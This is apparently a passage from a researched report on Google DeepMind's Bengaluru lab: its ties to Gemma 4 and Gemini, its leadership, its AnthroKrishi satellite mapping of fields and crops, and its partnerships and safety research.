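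Google may since have dropped the method. In April 2026, Chou and Chang's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* said that Gemma 4 would be the foundation for Gemini Nano 4. Nano 4 has a fast version based on Gemma 4's E2B model and a fuller one based on E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes per-layer embeddings in both models but never mentions MatFormer. It lists separate training set-ups, with 4,096 chips for E2B and 6,144 for E4B. Their main embedding tables also differ in size, whereas the nested models in the MatFormer paper share theirs. Google therefore appears to have trained the two Gemma 4 models separately.

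The Gemma 4 report lists Pradeep Shenoy, who headed the Bengaluru lab's cognitive modelling group, as a contributor, but not Jain or Partha Talukdar, who leads the language team. At least one of the lab's group leaders therefore worked on Gemma 4, but the list does not give contributors' locations or tasks.

### Agents and reinforcement learning

On 25 June 2026, Google advertised a post on the "Agents team at Deepmind India" in *Research Scientist, AQUA, DeepMind* (2026). The team develops new reinforcement learning algorithms, runs them at large scale and applies the results to Gemini and other Google products. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by using software tools. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agents are hard to train this way because the score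 often comes only after many actions, and it may be unclear which of them helped.

The lab's 2023 team list had no group called Agents. The new team may have grown out of Jain's, because both work on reinforcement learning and optimization, and their job advertisements contain nearly identical sentences about product launches. But the shared wording is weak evidence, since recruiters often reuse text.

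By 2025, Google had already made reinforcement learning a larger part of Gemini's training. For Gemini 2.5, it gave this stage more computing power and trained the models in settings that required several actions and the use of tools. Some rewards came from results that a program could check, and others from an AI model acting as a judge. This training matches the Agents team's subject, but Google's description of it does not mention Bengaluru. The team's advertisement also names no paper, algorithm or product launch, so its contribution to Gemini cannot yet be distinguished from that of Google's other teams.

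## Who leads the lab and what it does besides Gemini

Manish Gupta led the Bengaluru lab under its old name and stayed on when it joined Google DeepMind. He was still leading it in December 2025 and probably still is. Google replaced the head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, with no documented effect on the India lab. The lab's best-documented work outside Gemini is AnthroKrishi, which uses satellite images to map India's fields and identify the crops growing in them. AnthroKrishi has expanded since the lab joined Google DeepMind, while the lab's long-running project with the maternal health charity ARMMAN has ended.

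### Gupta, Rangarajan and the team leaders

Before joining Google, Gupta headed research centres in India for IBM and Xerox, according to his Google Research biography. He also led the team at IBM in New York that wrote the system software for the Blue Gene/L supercomputer.

Sources differ on how much of Asia Gupta covers. His biography mentions teams in India and Japan, but a news agency report in The Week, *Google to collaborate with IIT Bombay's BharatGen to build indigenous Indic language* (2025), called him senior director for "India and APAC", the Asia-Pacific region. The scientist Heiga Zen heads the Tokyo office and presented its work on Gemini's voice features and on AI for elderly care in September 2026, as ケータイ Watch reported in *Google DeepMind、日本のAI研究開発を紹介* (2026). Gupta therefore probably oversees research teams in Japan without running the Tokyo site.

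Rediff Money's *AI Impact* (22 December 2025) is the latest dated report to give Gupta's title. His biography gives the same title but is undated, so it is probable but unconfirmed that he still holds it in late 2026.

Anand Rangarajan has a more senior title than Gupta in the same city. He signed *Welcome to Ananta, Google India's new campus in Bengaluru* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2025) as a vice president of Google DeepMind. Saltmarch's *Anand Rangarajan* describes him as a vice president of engineering there and the site lead for Google Bangalore, a role that covers the whole office, including people who work on other products. His background is in product engineering. He worked on Gmail advertising and YouTube in California, moved to Bangalore in 2013, and then led teams for Search and Google Pay. Gupta speaks for the research, but their titles do not show whether he reports to Rangarajan.

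Partha Talukdar still heads the language group, and Alok Talekar leads research on agriculture and sustainability. Gaurav Aggarwal, an experienced colleague of Talekar's, had left for the Indian company Jio Platforms by 2025, according to the author list in *Smallholder Agricultural Landscape Understanding* (Dua, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The list does not give his former role, so it is unclear whether he led a team. Two of his co-authors, Radhika Dua and Amandeep Kaur, had moved to American universities, the usual next step for pre-doctoral researchers.

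### The August 2026 change

In early August 2026, Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Sundar Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, "Frontier AI research", and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers, according to the staff messages by Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist since the 2023 merger, left to start an independent company with his long-time colleague Sanjay Ghemawat.

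Pichai wanted to speed up work on models, and Hassabis wanted more time for the larger questions about advanced AI. Press coverage was mostly about the balance of power inside the company. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) reported new concerns that DeepMind was losing its autonomy within Google, and Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset* (2026) described power as shifting back to California.

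Neither staff message mentions India. Kavukcuoglu's listed duties do not include applied projects such as AnthroKrishi, but three weeks later Talekar was still writing as Google DeepMind's head of agricultural research. The Gemini teams in Bengaluru may have noticed little difference because, according to Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues had already been in charge of the models "for a while".

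### How AnthroKrishi maps fields

*Krishi* is Hindi for farming. The project grew out of the lab's computer vision group. *Agricultural Landscape Understanding At Country-Scale* (Dua, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) lists five of the eleven people on that group's 2023 staff list as authors. The paper gives their affiliation as "Google DeepMind, India", so the team had moved by November 2024, seven months after Google's second reorganisation.

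Most Indian farmers work less than two hectares, and their fields are hard to see in free satellite images, where each pixel covers a square 10 metres across. A field of a tenth of a hectare takes up about 10 of these pixels, compared with about 1,000 at a resolution of one metre, which is enough to trace its outline. The team therefore used much finer, commercial-grade images.

To train the model, annotators outlined everything relevant in 1,119 images, each covering a square with 450-metre sides. They marked 105,955 fields and 101,825 trees or patches of woodland, but only 456 farm ponds and 332 wells, so the model had far fewer examples of water sources. The model is a U-Net, a type of neural network that labels every pixel in an image. It also separates each field from its neighbours, and it can give a pixel two labels, since a tree may stand in a field.

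No single satellite image covers India, so the software joins fields that the edge of an image has cut in two. A field can also look different in each season or go undetected in some images. When several images give different outlines for the same field, the software chooses one by weighing quality against how recent the image is. The map covers 151.7 million hectares of fields.

In the most direct test of accuracy, partners checked the map on the ground in 19 villages in the state of Telangana. Dua, Agarwal and colleagues reported that the map was right for 82% of fields. The main errors were misplaced boundaries (8.18%) and single fields split into several (7.45%). On an existing set of Indian test images, results were mixed compared with earlier methods. The share of fields whose mapped and true shapes overlapped by at least half rose from 89% to 93%, but the median overlap fell from 0.85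 to 0.84.

### How it identifies crops

The crop model starts from the field map and adds readings from two European satellite systems, Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2, which pass over every three to eight days. Deshpande, Reehal and colleagues (2025), in *Farm-Level, In-Season Crop Identification for India*, prepared the training data in four steps:

1. They matched about 70,000 crop records, licensed from several partners, to fields on the map.
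2. They combined the satellite readings from inside each field into one series, leaving out the 10 metres next to the boundary.
3. They estimated when the farmer had sown and harvested, and dropped records that did not fit a plausible season for that crop.
4. They cut each season at 30-day intervals and gave the model only the year of readings before each cut, so that it would learn to recognise a crop still in the ground.

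More than half of the records were lost, leaving 32,208. The researchers also withheld each field's location and the date, because a model could guess the usual local crop from those details alone.

The model identifies twelve crops, which together cover nearly 90% of India's cultivated land. Its predictions improve over the first two or three months of a season. It recognises rice early but needs longer for maize and gram (chickpeas), and it does poorly on sorghum and on maize grown in the monsoon.

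Deshpande and colleagues reported 94% agreement with the 2023–24 crop census in winter and 75% in the monsoon season. These figures are easy to mistake for the share of fields that the model gets right. They are cosine similarities, which compare the mix of crops in two sets of totals and ignore the size of the totals. Suppose the census counts 60 hectares of wheat and 40 of mustard, and the model finds 30 and 20. The model has missed half the land, but the proportions match, so it scores 100%. The monsoon results for individual states show how much this matters:

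| State, monsoon season | Area in census (million hectares) | Area predicted (million hectares) | Similarity of crop mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.98 |
| West Bengal | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.97 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 12.3 | 11.0 | 0.92 |
| Rajasthan | 15.9 | 10.3 | 0.66 |
| Karnataka | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.38 |
| All 26 states tested | 113.3 | 91.1 | 0.75 |

West Bengal scored almost as well as Punjab, although the model found only about a third of West Bengal's cropland. In Karnataka, the model found most of the cropland but got the mix of crops badly wrong. Some of the gaps in area may come from errors in the field map or the census.

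### Who uses the maps

Google offers the data for free through two programming interfaces, one for fields and one for crops. It updates the field data every six to twelve months and the crop data every 15 days, according to Google's *Understanding the data*. Each prediction comes with a confidence score, and for crops Google advises users to look at the model's second-ranked prediction as well as its first.

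Access to the data began in India. In October 2025 Google opened it to selected testers in Malaysia, Vietnam, Indonesia and Japan, as Talekar, Singh and Montgomery announced in *Sowing Seeds of Agri AI models, from India to APAC* (2025). By August 2026 it also covered Kenya, Uganda, Ghana, Rwanda, Nigeria and Zambia, and people could view the field map in Google Earth.

*Scaling Agri Resilience* (Talekar, 2026) describes several users. Telangana has added both datasets to its public exchange for farming data, where officials use the field map to check earlier surveys. Karnataka's water department uses them to plan for 2.6 million hectares of irrigated land. Terrastack, an Indian startup, combines them with land records and market data to help farmers get formal credit. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization plans to add the data to its global crop maps, in a project with $2.5 million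 from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm.

These examples show that governments and companies have adopted the data, but not how much farmers have gained. Talekar mentioned more than five million farmers in Telangana, but that is how many the state's data exchange is meant to serve. He gave no figures for how many had used the maps or how much their incomes had changed. The results in Karnataka also deserve caution because the crop model did badly there during the 2023 monsoon, although Google may have improved it since.

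### The health and social-good groups

Milind Tambe's social-good work continued after the move, with the ARMMAN calling system running until the summer of 2025. His undated Google Research profile lists him at Google DeepMind but does not give his group's current size or projects.

It is less clear what became of the health group, a team of five in 2023. A 2022 project, with Gupta as a co-author, tested PACE, a set of rules for sending people encouraging messages about walking. In a three-week trial, a human coach passed on PACE's suggested messages to 15 people, while 18 others had a coach who worked without PACE. Both groups averaged about 6,600 steps a day, but the trial was too small to detect a modest difference.

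Google still does health research in India, but it is unclear from its recent announcements whether the Bengaluru group is involved. In *Powering India's AI Progress* (2025), Google offered $400,000 for Indian health models based on MedGemma, its open medical model, and described work with the National Health Authority to put patient records into a standard format. It presented both as company programmes and did not name the lab.

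### Partnerships with Indian institutions

Google's announcements about India often combine research, donations and product deals, and only some of these have a clear link to the lab.

| Partnership | What Google provides | Connection to the Bengaluru lab |
|---|---|---|
| State governments and startups, farming data | Free field and crop data | Direct: AnthroKrishi builds the models |
| BharatGen, an AI project at IIT Bombay (July 2025) | Joint work on speech recognition and speech synthesis for Indic languages | Probable: Gupta announced it, and it matches the language group's subject |
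| Four government AI centres (December 2025) | $8 million | None stated: a Google.org grant |
| Indic language research hub at IIT Bombay (December 2025) | $2 million | Indirect: a Google.org grant in memory of Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind |
| Anusandhan National Research Foundation (February 2026) | Access to AI tools for science, and training | None stated: Google DeepMind, Google Research and Google.org run it together |

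The farming data is part of a national partnership that Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli announced in *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (2026). The partnership also covers Gemini in schools, interactive textbooks and wind forecasts for the electricity grid. Of these projects, only the farming data can be traced to a Bengaluru team.

### Safety research

Most public evidence of safety research in Bengaluru dates from before the move. The lab's old team page at Google Research listed safety, robustness, calibration, fairness and explainability among its scientific goals. A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its stated confidence implies, and an explainable one lets people see why it gave an answer.

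Researchers at the lab published on reliability and fairness. Gupta and his colleagues worked on detecting images unlike those a network was trained on, because networks often misjudge such images with great confidence. In a 2023 paper, Simran Khanuja, Sebastian Ruder and others used the Gini coefficient, a measure of economic inequality, to assess how unevenly language technology serves speakers of Indian languages. Talukdar's group also tested language models for caste bias. None of this work dealt with the risk that a highly capable AI system might deceive people or escape their control.

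Since the move, the lab has been in the same unit as Google's Responsible AI teams, which joined Google DeepMind in 2024. That could have made safety work easier, but there is no clear evidence either way. The Bengaluru teams best known from job advertisements work on languages, efficiency, agents and farming. None is a dedicated safety team, though individual researchers may still work on safety. Google DeepMind filed its February 2026 announcement about India under "Responsibility & Safety", but the most relevant part is a promise of safeguards in an AI assistant for schoolchildren.

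### Gemini and applied work since the move

The lab seems to have turned further towards Gemini. In 2023 none of its stated goals mentioned the model, whereas three of the four teams in those advertisements now work on large models. The end of the ARMMAN project and Divy Thakkar's move from Tambe's group to Gemini partnerships also suggest this shift. But the shift began before the reorganisation, when Jain's and Talukdar's groups were already working on PaLM 2, and no evidence connects the end of the ARMMAN project to the reorganisation.

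AnthroKrishi is the main evidence that applied work could do well in Google DeepMind. Since 2024 the team has published a national field map, added crops and expanded to ten more countries. It is uncertain how much of this resulted from the move, because the images for the field map date from 2019 to 2021 and the team had presented its method for detecting growing seasons by 2023. The project also depends on the rest of Google. Of the crop paper's 23 authors, 11 gave affiliations outside Google DeepMind, and Google's *How AI is improving agriculture sustainability in India* presented the project as joint work with another team, Google Partner Innovation. Google DeepMind has nevertheless continued to invest in it. When advertising for an AnthroKrishi scientist, Google DeepMind set the team the goal of forecasting each field's harvest, which is harder than identifying crops.
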